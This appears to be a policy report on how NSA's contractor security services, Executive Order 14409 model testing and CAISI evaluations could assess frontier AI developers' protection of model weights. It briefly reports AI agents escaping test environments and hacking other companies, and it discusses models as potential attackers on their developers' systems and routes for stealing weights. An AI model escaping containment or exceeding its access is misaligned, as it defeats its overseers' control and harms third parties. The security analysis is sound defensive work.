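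A developer can authorize a penetration test of its own cloud accounts, but not of the provider's underlying infrastructure, which other customers share. Providers often let customers test their own accounts under standing rules, but those rules rarely allow attacks on the shared infrastructure, which a foreign spy would have no reason to avoid. Unless the provider also signs the agreement, the testers have to stop there, and the report should include that limit. The agreement should also specify the test's starting point, because NSA's automated test can imitate an outsider or a malicious insider, with or without a password, and a good result against an outsider is weak evidence of security against an insider.

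The simplest way to avoid problems with a developer's customers is to keep testers away from their data. The developer's terms of service may allow it to bring in security testers, but customers who accepted those terms probably did not expect them to come from an intelligence agency. In a penetration test, using invented records in place of customer data solves most of this problem. It helps less in a red-team exercise, where the team chooses its own route and may come across a real database. The team should then leave, note how it got in and tell the developer's contact.

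The red team can show that the weights could be stolen without taking them. It only has to gain read access to the real file, and it can then use the decoy to test whether anyone notices a very large file leaving the network. Very few people at the developer should know about the exercise, because guards who expect an attack behave differently, so consent has to come from the developer's top executives. A security manager who approved the attempt alone might be risking a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars without the authority to do so.

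Finding a real intruder is a reason to stop either of the last two activities. If testers carry on, they may destroy evidence or lead the developer to mistake the intruder's activity for part of the test. The developer should deal with the break-in, and the two sides can agree on a new date later.

### How consent can fail

A developer can sign an agreement that looks generous and still keep NSA away from its weakest systems. It might offer its well-guarded main cluster for testing but leave out an old backup server or the laptops its researchers use to run experiments. This is not necessarily bad faith, since companies often leave out fragile systems for fear of breaking them. To guard against such gaps, the agreement should base its scope on a list of every place where a full copy of the model's weights exists or could exist. The developer writes the list, and examiners check it against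 storage records and network traffic. The developer can still exclude a system, but it has to give a reason, and the exclusion goes into the report. If a route to the weights remains untested, NSA should not give an overall verdict.

Withdrawal is harder to deal with, because a company would be foolish to sign an agreement it could never leave. But if testers find on the third day that any engineer can copy the weights, the developer could end the exercise on the fourth and leave NSA with an incomplete assessment. The agreement should therefore let the developer halt any test at once, for any reason, but require notice, say 30 days, to end the whole assessment. NSA could still write up what it had found by then and record who ended the work and when. The agreed recipients of the result would get this shorter report. Testers should also tell the developer about serious flaws the day they find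 them, so that it has less reason to dread the final report.

The fear that data will be shared further is the hardest of the three to address, because NSA is also a spy agency and its director answers to the Secretary of War. A flaw that testers find in a developer's cloud software may exist in the same software abroad, where NSA's hackers could use it. Officials told The New York Times that NSA is evaluating how well Mythos can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A developer would have trouble explaining to overseas customers why it had shown its logs to such an agency.

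The Anthropic dispute gives developers a more concrete reason to worry. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation," partly because the company trained the model and could in theory send out updates. A security assessment would record that kind of fact, such as who can change a model and how. Seventeen former national security officials urged the court to reconsider, warning in a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that the ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor."

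These officials were arguing one side of a contract dispute. There is no public evidence that the government used data from an NSA security service against Anthropic, and the company's continued dealings with NSA suggest that a bitter fight with the Pentagon need not end cooperation with the agency. Still, a cautious general counsel would notice that the same department signs the non-disclosure agreement and decides who is a supply-chain risk.

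The obvious safeguard is a written limit on how NSA may use the developer's data. NSA would use the data only to help the developer defend itself and to reach the agreed finding. It would keep the data from its hacking teams and from officials who choose suppliers, and delete it by a set date. The document would list any exceptions, such as evidence of a serious crime. Both the NSA director and the Secretary should sign it, since the director's promise may not bind the Secretary. Even then, it could not override a court order or a later act of Congress.

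The developer should hand over as little as possible. Examiners can read logs and configuration files on the developer's machines, at its premises, and leave with only their notes and the finding. NSA would lose some ability to compare the logs with its secret intelligence, but it could recover part of that by bringing a list of suspicious addresses on a secure laptop and running the search on site. The developer would have to allow a machine it could not inspect into its building, and its security staff might well object.

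## What the centers' existing services reveal about a company

NSA already gets a partial view of defense contractors' networks through domain filtering, external scans, threat sharing and automated penetration tests. These four services suit small suppliers with few security staff. A frontier developer could use all four and NSA would still know little about how well it protects its model weights.

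### The domain filter

Before a computer can connect to a website, it has to look up the numerical address of the site's server by querying the domain name system (DNS). Malicious software makes the same kind of query when it contacts the attackers who control it. A contractor that uses NSA's Protective DNS service sends its queries to a commercial provider, which checks each domain against lists of malicious and suspicious ones. If the domain is on a list, the provider refuses the query and the connection fails.

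The filter's blocklists combine commercial threat feeds with domains that NSA has found through intercepted communications, research and partners. Bickley told ClearanceJobs that NSA was adding about 100 indicators a week. NSA (2024) explained in an article about small suppliers that it receives the DNS data of the companies it protects and analyzes it to see how foreign states are targeting contractors. One of these suppliers, a manufacturer with 8 to 32 workers, had the filter running in 15 minutes.

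In May 2024, the provider was handling 70 million queries a day. By November, NSA claimed that the service had blocked 4 billion instances of malicious or suspicious activity. NSA's own indicators accounted for more than 140 million of these blocks, or about 3.5 percent. The rest were presumably based on commercial feeds, which a developer could buy without NSA's help. But the number of blocks is a poor measure of value, because an infected laptop may try the same address thousands of times a day, while a single block on a foreign intelligence service's server could stop a serious theft.

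NSA could learn from DNS records which outside services a developer's computers contact and when, but not what the computers send. Attackers sometimes smuggle data out inside DNS queries, but each query has room for only about 150 bytes of it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so sending it this way would take about 13 billion queries, roughly as many as the provider handled for all its customers in six months of 2024. A thief could more easily send the model over an ordinary connection to a rented server. That takes one DNS query, or none if the thief's software already has the server's numerical address, and the filter blocks the query only if the domain is on a list.

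### The external scan

NSA's second service, Attack Surface Management, begins with an inventory of the company's internet-facing machines. According to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*, NSA uses commercial services to scan them for vulnerabilities. NSA ranks the results, putting flaws that attackers are exploiting near the top, and sends the company a report with advice on fixing them. NSA learns which machines the company exposes and which known flaws they have. If it scans again, it can also see how quickly the company fixes those flaws.

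NSA claimed in its November 2024 leaflet to have found more than 30,000 high-criticality vulnerabilities. The leaflet doesn't give the number of companies or the period covered, so it is hard to tell how many of these vulnerabilities the typical customer had.

The scan does address a common way for attackers to get in. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Bickley said Chinese state hackers' favorite method was still to exploit known flaws that companies had not patched on internet-facing systems. She added that they were getting good at using AI to find such systems in bulk (Infosecurity Magazine, *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program*, 2025).

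A frontier developer probably scans its own systems already, so NSA would mainly help by telling it which flaws foreign hackers are using that week. But a clean scan only means that an attacker would have to get in another way, such as with an engineer's stolen password.

### Threat intelligence in both directions

NSA analysts are most directly involved in the third service, Threat Intelligence Collaboration. They open a secure channel to the company's analysts and send non-public intelligence on how foreign states are attacking defense contractors. The company's analysts can search their logs for the same activity and send back questions and findings. If the exchange reveals a weakness at one company, NSA can warn others that may share it.

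In an example from 2024, which Jami Wise, deputy chief of NSA's China Strategy Center, described at a conference, NSA learned that hackers were targeting a capability sold by one of its partners. NSA bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and worked with four companies to reduce the threat. An AI developer that used the same device to guard its training network would benefit a lot. NSA would learn how the device could fail, but it might not know how the developer had set it up or whether the developer had installed the fix.

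The published results are mostly counts of messages. INSA's *Harnessing the Power of Industry Partnership* describes an early panel discussion, by which time the number of "analytical exchanges" with industry was already above 4,000. NSA also says the service has exposed and stopped active attempts by foreign states against some of its hundreds of customers. Stopped attempts would be much better evidence of success than message counts, but NSA does not say how many there were.

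### Automated penetration tests

NSA still listed automated penetration testing among its services in August 2026. The security company Horizon3.ai handles enrollment and supplies the software, NodeZero, but contractors run the tests themselves. NodeZero searches the contractor's internal network for exposed passwords, badly configured machines and known flaws, and tries to combine them into a route to valuable systems. The contractor receives a ranked list of the weaknesses with instructions for fixing them.

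NSA's service page does not specify which results NSA receives, but it must get some detail about individual companies, because Bickley described one in her Black Hat talk. A research company with several defense contracts joined the program in January 2025. Within five minutes, the software reached a shared folder of more than three million files, including very sensitive information on nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

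This is the kind of discovery that would matter most at a frontier developer. If the software could get from an ordinary employee's laptop to the folder holding the weights, the developer would have a serious problem, because an attacker might be able to take the same route.

Bickley reported that in the program's first year, 200 contractors ran 20,000 hours of tests, found 50,000 vulnerabilities and fixed about 70 percent of them. Snehal Antani, Horizon3.ai's chief executive, said at the time that the program would grow to 1,000 contractors in 2025, but the company's web page *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)* later put the number at 713. Antani estimates that there are 300,000 companies in the defense industrial base.

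Horizon3.ai's white paper *NodeZero Federal* (2026) gives fuller totals for May 2026, with more than 23,000 tests on 2.7 million devices. It reports over 690,000 weaknesses and possible attack paths, but the software exploited only about 126,000 weaknesses, more than half of low severity. Contractors had fixed just over half of the critical ones, about 15,000 of 29,000. Antani has said that participants closed 71 percent of critical findings within 30 days. Both figures can be right only if they cover different findings. For example, the higher figure may come from an earlier period, or the totals may leave out fixes that nobody confirmed with a second test.

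NSA and the companies it pays produced all of these numbers. They are decent evidence that contractors use the services and fix many of the flaws the services find, but weaker evidence that the services keep foreign states out, since a company can fix most of its flaws and still lose its secrets through one that remains. An audit by the Defense Department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, could test this by comparing break-ins at similar contractors with and without the services.

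A good test result at a frontier developer would also not prove that the developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Antani said the software typically took 13 minutes to gain full control of a "domain," the system that manages accounts across an office network. It took 89 minutes to obtain a user's credentials for Amazon's cloud. A developer's training machines are probably more like the cloud than an office network, and its security team is much larger than a small contractor's, so the software might find nothing. But a foreign intelligence service could spend months on the same network, exploit flaws that aren't on any public list, and bribe an employee.

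### Warnings to AI developers

NSA's dealings with AI developers have been more selective. Kristina Walter, who took over the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in June 2024, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies." She would not name them, but said NSA chose them according to their likely impact on national security. OpenAI was an obvious guess because Nakasone had joined its board by then, but Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that role.

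Walter described the partnerships as a way to exchange information. NSA would tell developers what it knew about foreign states that were attacking AI or using it maliciously, and the developers would disrupt the activity. For example, a developer can close the account of a foreign hacker who is using its chatbot to write malicious code, or have its security team search for a hacker who is trying to break in. Neither response requires NSA to look at the developer's network. Walter added that companies could do what they wanted with the information, so NSA may not know whether a developer has acted on a warning.

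Walter also planned to publish advisories jointly with AI companies. Only NSA, CISA and the FBI signed the distillation advisory of 8 September 2026, though developers had supplied some of the groundwork. Anthropic had made similar accusations in February 2026, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The company alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Lyngaas reports in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

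In April, the White House science office sent federal agencies a memo on the problem, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration also planned to share intelligence with American companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The public advisory followed more than four months later. NSA may have warned developers privately in the meantime, but they needed its help less than usual because the suspicious queries were in their own records.

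The advisory is unusually detailed. It matches each Chinese company with the American models it targeted, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The companies bought cheap access through a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations." MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, because a rival model can learn more from a worked solution than from an answer alone. If a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations.

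The agencies' advice on spotting odd accounts was fairly practical. A developer can compare an account's usage with what is normal for its subscription, flag new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Altering the answers given to suspected distillers is riskier because, as The Next Web pointed out, a developer that suspects the wrong customers will be selling them a worse product without telling them.

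An outsider can learn from this that several leading developers had trouble controlling who used their models, but cannot learn who inside the companies can read the weights.

The advisory was also open to everyone. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water utilities, labels it TLP:CLEAR, meaning recipients may share it freely. For anything more sensitive, developers depend on private channels. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies wanted the government and allied countries to join in sharing intelligence, but SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would have.

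Developers already have their own channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body he directs, had agreed to share such information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member, although Grok was among the distillers' targets. Meserole said that many developers also had voluntary channels to the government, citing CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center. He advised strengthening these channels rather than building new ones.

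Security clearances may limit what NSA can share through any of these channels. Federal agencies can share classified threat information with company staff who hold suitable clearances, but it is unclear how many such staff each frontier developer has. Developers that supply models for classified military systems probably employ some, but those employees may work on government contracts rather than on the team that protects the model weights.

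Even a cleared security engineer could not type a classified server address into the company's ordinary log-search tool, because that would put classified information on an unclassified system. NSA would have to declassify the address or arrange a search on approved equipment. This is one reason why the Collaboration Center works so hard to lower the classification of its warnings, and why a developer may receive a server address without learning who uses it or how NSA found out.

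### Comparing the services with routes to the weights

Google's threat intelligence team warned on the day of the distillation advisory that hackers were increasingly going after AI assets, including model weights, as Lyngaas reported. A thief who wants the weights themselves has at least four routes:

- An insider, such as an engineer with permission to read the weights, can copy them.
- An outside hacker can break into the training cluster, the group of linked machines on which the developer trains the model.
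- Someone with physical access to the data center can remove a drive or attach a device to a machine.
- An attacker can tamper with the supply chain by altering hardware or software before the developer installs it.

The table shows what NSA's services could observe on each route and where each service falls on the five-step scale from general guidance to independent assessment. It assumes the developer enrolls the relevant systems.

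| Service | Step on the scale | Insider | Break-in to the training cluster | Physical access | Supply-chain tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain filter | 2, threat sharing | Only if the insider's computer looks up a listed domain | Only if the intruder's software looks up a listed domain | No | Only if the altered part looks up a listed domain |
| External scan | 4, testing within an agreed scope | No | Known flaws in internet-facing machines that could let an intruder in | No | Known flaws in exposed products, but not hidden changes |
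| Threat intelligence exchange | 2, or 3 when NSA specialists help with a particular problem | Only if NSA has intelligence on the insider | Only if NSA knows of the attacker's plans, tools or servers | Only if NSA learns of the plan | Only if NSA learns of the tampering |
| Automated penetration test | 4, testing within an agreed scope | What an insider's account can reach | Routes through the tested network | No | Known flaws, but not hidden changes |
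| Partnerships with AI developers | 2, threat sharing | As for the threat intelligence exchange | As for the threat intelligence exchange | As for the threat intelligence exchange | As for the threat intelligence exchange |
| Distillation advisory | 1, general guidance | No | No | No | No |

The domain filter is a little hard to place on the scale. It works by sharing threat information, but NSA receives a steady stream of queries rather than only what the developer chooses to mention. Those queries could reveal an infected machine the developer didn't know about, but not which machines held the weights.

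An insider is the hardest case for the services. Suppose an engineer who works on the model copies its weights to a private account at a large cloud provider. The filter records only a query for a legitimate domain that hundreds of colleagues use every day. The external scan finds nothing, because the engineer hasn't exposed a machine to the internet. The penetration test might have shown beforehand that the engineer's account could open the file, but the engineer needs that access to do the job. Only the intelligence exchange might help, if NSA intercepted messages between the engineer and a foreign handler. The developer would protect itself better by limiting how many people can copy the whole file and raising an alarm whenever a very large transfer begins, but none of the four services checks whether it has done either.

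The services are more useful against a break-in to the training cluster. The scan can find an unpatched entry point, the test can follow a route inward, and the developer can learn from a warning which intruder to look for. But the results depend on the agreed scope. A test that covers only the office network might produce an excellent report without examining the systems that hold the weights.

To check physical access, NSA would need to send people to the data center to look at locks, visitor records, and the handling of broken drives. To check for supply-chain tampering, it would need purchase records, samples of the equipment, and specialists who could compare the equipment's built-in software with the manufacturer's version. NSA did something similar when it bought the device that hackers were targeting, but it was following up a specific piece of intelligence. The existing services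 would not examine a developer's altered equipment this way before it came to NSA's attention.

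## What government testing of models shows about their developers

NSA also has contact with frontier developers through their models. Since June 2026 it has formally helped decide which models are good enough at hacking to warrant early government scrutiny, and its own staff use commercial models in their work. This involvement could bring the agency closer to developers than the contractor services do. But the tests measure the models' capabilities and don't assess their developers' security.

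### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In the spring of 2026, officials were weighing at least two ideas, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some wanted the government to get new models first, but without the power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was also drafting a framework that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which adopted something close to the first idea.

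Section 3 of the order covers model testing. The President gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security secretaries 60 days to carry it out. The NSA director acts for the Secretary of War, and the CISA director acts for the Secretary of Homeland Security.

The agencies' first task was to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing the hacking skills of different models. They also had to set the threshold a model must pass to become a "covered frontier model." The order mentions only cyber capabilities here, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify under its terms. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

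The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the CISA director and officials in the War Department, none of whom can veto it.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer can also help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public a month later. The government's access could begin as early as 30 January, 30 days before the power companies receive the model. Because 30 days is the maximum,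 a developer that offered only a week would still be within the framework.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These seem meant to protect the developer's model while officials have it. Nothing else in section 3 concerns guarding a model against theft, and these requirements cover the government's handling of the model, not the developer's. A developer has good reason to insist on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

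Section 3 does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Even if NSA found that a model could break into almost any system, the section would give it no power to delay the release. The government has other means of pressure, however. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

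### What happened after the August deadline

A White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

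Officials went through the White House's framework for testing AI models with industry on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies there. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies also heard a public event would follow later that month. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

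Outsiders know its contents only from leaks. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, be state of the art, and pose national security risks, but "state of the art" is not clearly defined. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the administration was considering an extension to open models. Leaving them out could be a serious gap in a program about misuse. It matters much less for theft, because a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from being stolen.

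There is no public list of participants, and attending a briefing does not mean a company has signed up. NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not name any companies when he spoke about the program in August. DiMolfetta noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully running or that any developer had supplied a model through it. Some companies may stay out because they know too little about it. More than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed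 framework.

Most of the visible activity since then has been outside the testing program. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October the President announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names the three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The four leaders have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. NSA's director is not one of them, though Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. There is no public sign that the Force has changed the benchmark, the threshold or the terms of access.

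Separately, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on 29 September that commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have an independent board committee meet by 31 January.

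These auditors are supposed to monitor model safety, including whether a company can stop its own models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Some of these controls would also help against a spy. For example, an alarm that goes off when a model opens a restricted folder might also catch an engineer who opens it. But the published commitments do not mention foreign intelligence services or model weights, so an auditor could do the job as described without asking about either.

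*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to place outside experts in their development process who could blow the whistle if they saw something wrong. If security is part of the job, someone who works inside a developer for months could learn far more about its security than someone who tests its model for 30 days.

The Justice Department has dealt with foreign interference more directly. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department announced a task force on 5 November on the compromise of American AI by foreign states, criminals and others, and the task force will work with Clayton. Prosecutors may deter some thieves, but they usually begin work after a crime.

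### NSA's own access to models

Kosiba said NSA wants "access to all the models" from developers. DiMolfetta pointed out that this could mean several things. NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy on government machines, or get access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant, or whether anyone had given NSA an unreleased model.

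The best-documented case is Mythos. Besides studying its use against foreign networks, NSA has been using the model to test the defenses of US military networks, according to current and former officials cited by The New York Times, whose report DiMolfetta relayed. NSA could learn a lot from this work about the military's networks and about Mythos, but not much about Anthropic's network unless the company let the agency use the model to test it.

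Parts of NSA temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. This suggests that at least some NSA staff were using the model through a service the company controlled, although lawyers could also have told them to stop using a copy on the agency's own machines. If they were using the company's service, their access gave them no more insight than any other customer had into where the weights were stored.

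The December warning about encryption is the clearest sign of joint work. NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office worked with the developers to assess the developers' discoveries and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). It is unclear whether the developers used the June framework to report the discoveries.

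### CAISI's tests

NSA came late to this kind of testing. The Commerce Department's CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. The agreements allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The total is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many evaluations concerned hacking or how thorough they were.

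The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position has weakened. It has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

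| | NSA under Executive Order 14409 | CAISI under its agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests measure | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security |
| Developers taking part | Not public | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| When the government gets access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release |
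| Reported number of tests | None | More than 40 by May 2026 |
| Formal decision | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | None announced |
| Examination of the developer's defenses | Not mentioned in the order | Not mentioned in public accounts |

No public document divides the work between CAISI and NSA. The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent institute, only a consulting role in the benchmark and the framework. CAISI would sensibly run a broad range of tests, and NSA would handle the hacking tests that draw on secret knowledge of foreign networks. They might also work together through the taskforce. But both can test unreleased models for hacking ability in classified settings, so a developer might have to undergo similar tests twice.

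### What a high score says about theft

Two equally capable models would get the same score on NSA's benchmark even if their developers protected them very differently. One developer might keep its model's weights on isolated machines and require two senior employees to approve any copy, while the other might keep them in a shared folder that 300 engineers can open. NSA could conclude from a high score that both models were worth stealing, but the score would give it no reason to worry more about the second developer than the first.

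The score does help show how much protection a model needs. A foreign intelligence service would gain far more from stealing a model that is expert at hacking than from stealing a mediocre chatbot, because it could copy the model and use it in attacks. When the NSA director designates a model as covered, NSA could therefore offer the developer a security assessment before release. The order doesn't provide for this, but NSA could propose it as part of a partnership under NSPM-11.

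The score also directly measures the ability of one possible attacker, the model itself. Sanger recounts that AI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked into other companies during the summer of 2026. A developer whose model passes NSA's threshold has a very capable hacker running on its own machines, and it needs defenses that would hold if the model attacked them. NSA could use the score to describe this threat to the developer, but someone would have to test the defenses to find out whether they would hold.

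### What testers might notice along the way

A tester with early access may still pick up some hints about a developer's security, depending on how the developer provides the model.

If NSA staff log in to a service run by the developer, they can see how the developer checks their identities and whether it notices strange behavior. If a tester shared a password with a colleague in another state and the developer did not react for two weeks, that would be a bad sign, particularly if the account gave access to a version of the model without safeguards. However, a developer that monitors its customers loosely might still guard its weights very well, because different teams often do the two jobs.

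NSA would learn more if the developer gave it a copy of the weights to run on government machines, because someone would have to retrieve the file, encrypt it, move it and send the key. NSA would see how the file arrived and could ask who had approved the export. If one engineer arranged everything in an afternoon, that engineer could perhaps make a copy for someone else too. A transfer that took three weeks and four signatures would show that the developer has a procedure, but not that a thief couldn't get around it. The handover would also create another copy for foreign spies to target.

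Negotiations over access could also reveal how a developer protects its models. A developer might insist that NSA keep the model on a machine with no internet connection, in a room that only named people can enter. NSA could then ask whether the developer treats its own copies the same way. The developer would not have to answer, but its failure to do so would also be informative.

The Congressional Research Service expected that companies taking part might face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the company's own red-team results. Such questions can touch on security, since a company's red team may have found ways to access the weights, but they would mostly help NSA understand the model.

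These hints would help NSA decide what to examine, but they would be poor grounds for judging a developer's security. They depend on which employees deal with NSA, and a developer that expects to be watched can assign its most careful people. The nondisclosure and use terms might also prevent testers from passing on what they notice to colleagues who work on developers' security. If a developer wants NSA to use these observations, the access agreement should allow it explicitly.

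### Who checks NSA's judgment

The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. The phrase "Such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, but it might also cover deciding whether a particular model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as covering both. She objects that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

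The objection is fair. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration, and a classified benchmark is hard for anyone else to check. If the test were badly designed, a very capable hacking model could fall below the threshold. The government would then never ask for early access, and nobody outside it would know that the test had failed.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers have secure buildings and experience in AI and cyber defense, and developers don't fund them. Officials would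 still make the final decision.

This would make the assessors independent of developers, but less so of the government. Liu sees the centers' existing working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help the work start quickly, but they could make a center reluctant to tell an important client that its test is flawed. A small panel that includes academics with security clearances, or a second center that reports to Congress, would reduce this risk.

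Her proposal is about testing models, so the government would not learn about developers' defenses by adopting it. She models the final step on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. FedRAMP is closer to a security assessment in one respect, because its assessors examine how well a provider protects its service. OpenAI already sells models to federal agencies through a FedRAMP-authorized service. The authorization is some evidence about that service's defenses, but it need not cover the machines on which OpenAI trains its models.

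Liu also wants CAISI's parent institute to consult NSA and CISA on criteria for choosing trusted partners and publish the criteria. Partners get powerful models before the public does, and a spy might find it easier to break into a partner than into the developer. The criteria should therefore include how well a partner protects its access.

### The case for secrecy

The administration's defenders say the framework should stay private for national security and because it is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. A column in Semafor adds that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That head start could help with both attack and defense, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

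These arguments are strongest for the benchmark. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Questions based on real weaknesses in foreign networks would also reveal those weaknesses. An official list of covered models might help thieves choose targets, although developers' announcements already make that fairly easy.

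The reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the program's rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that the government may need to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works." Others object to running the program in a national security setting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. She has co-sponsored a bill to put it there.

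Chilson's distinction seems right, and it matters for security as well as for fairness to small companies. The unpublished framework may or may not include questions about how developers protect a covered model. Publishing the terms of access would show whether it does, without revealing any test questions.

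## What an assessment would examine and against which standard

NSA would need a standard to judge how well a developer protects a model. Several candidates exist, but they were designed for different attackers, and some don't specify an attacker.

### RAND's five security levels

The most useful scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system could probably stop. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier developers, and identified 38 ways to steal a company's model weights.

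| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access controls; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
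| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

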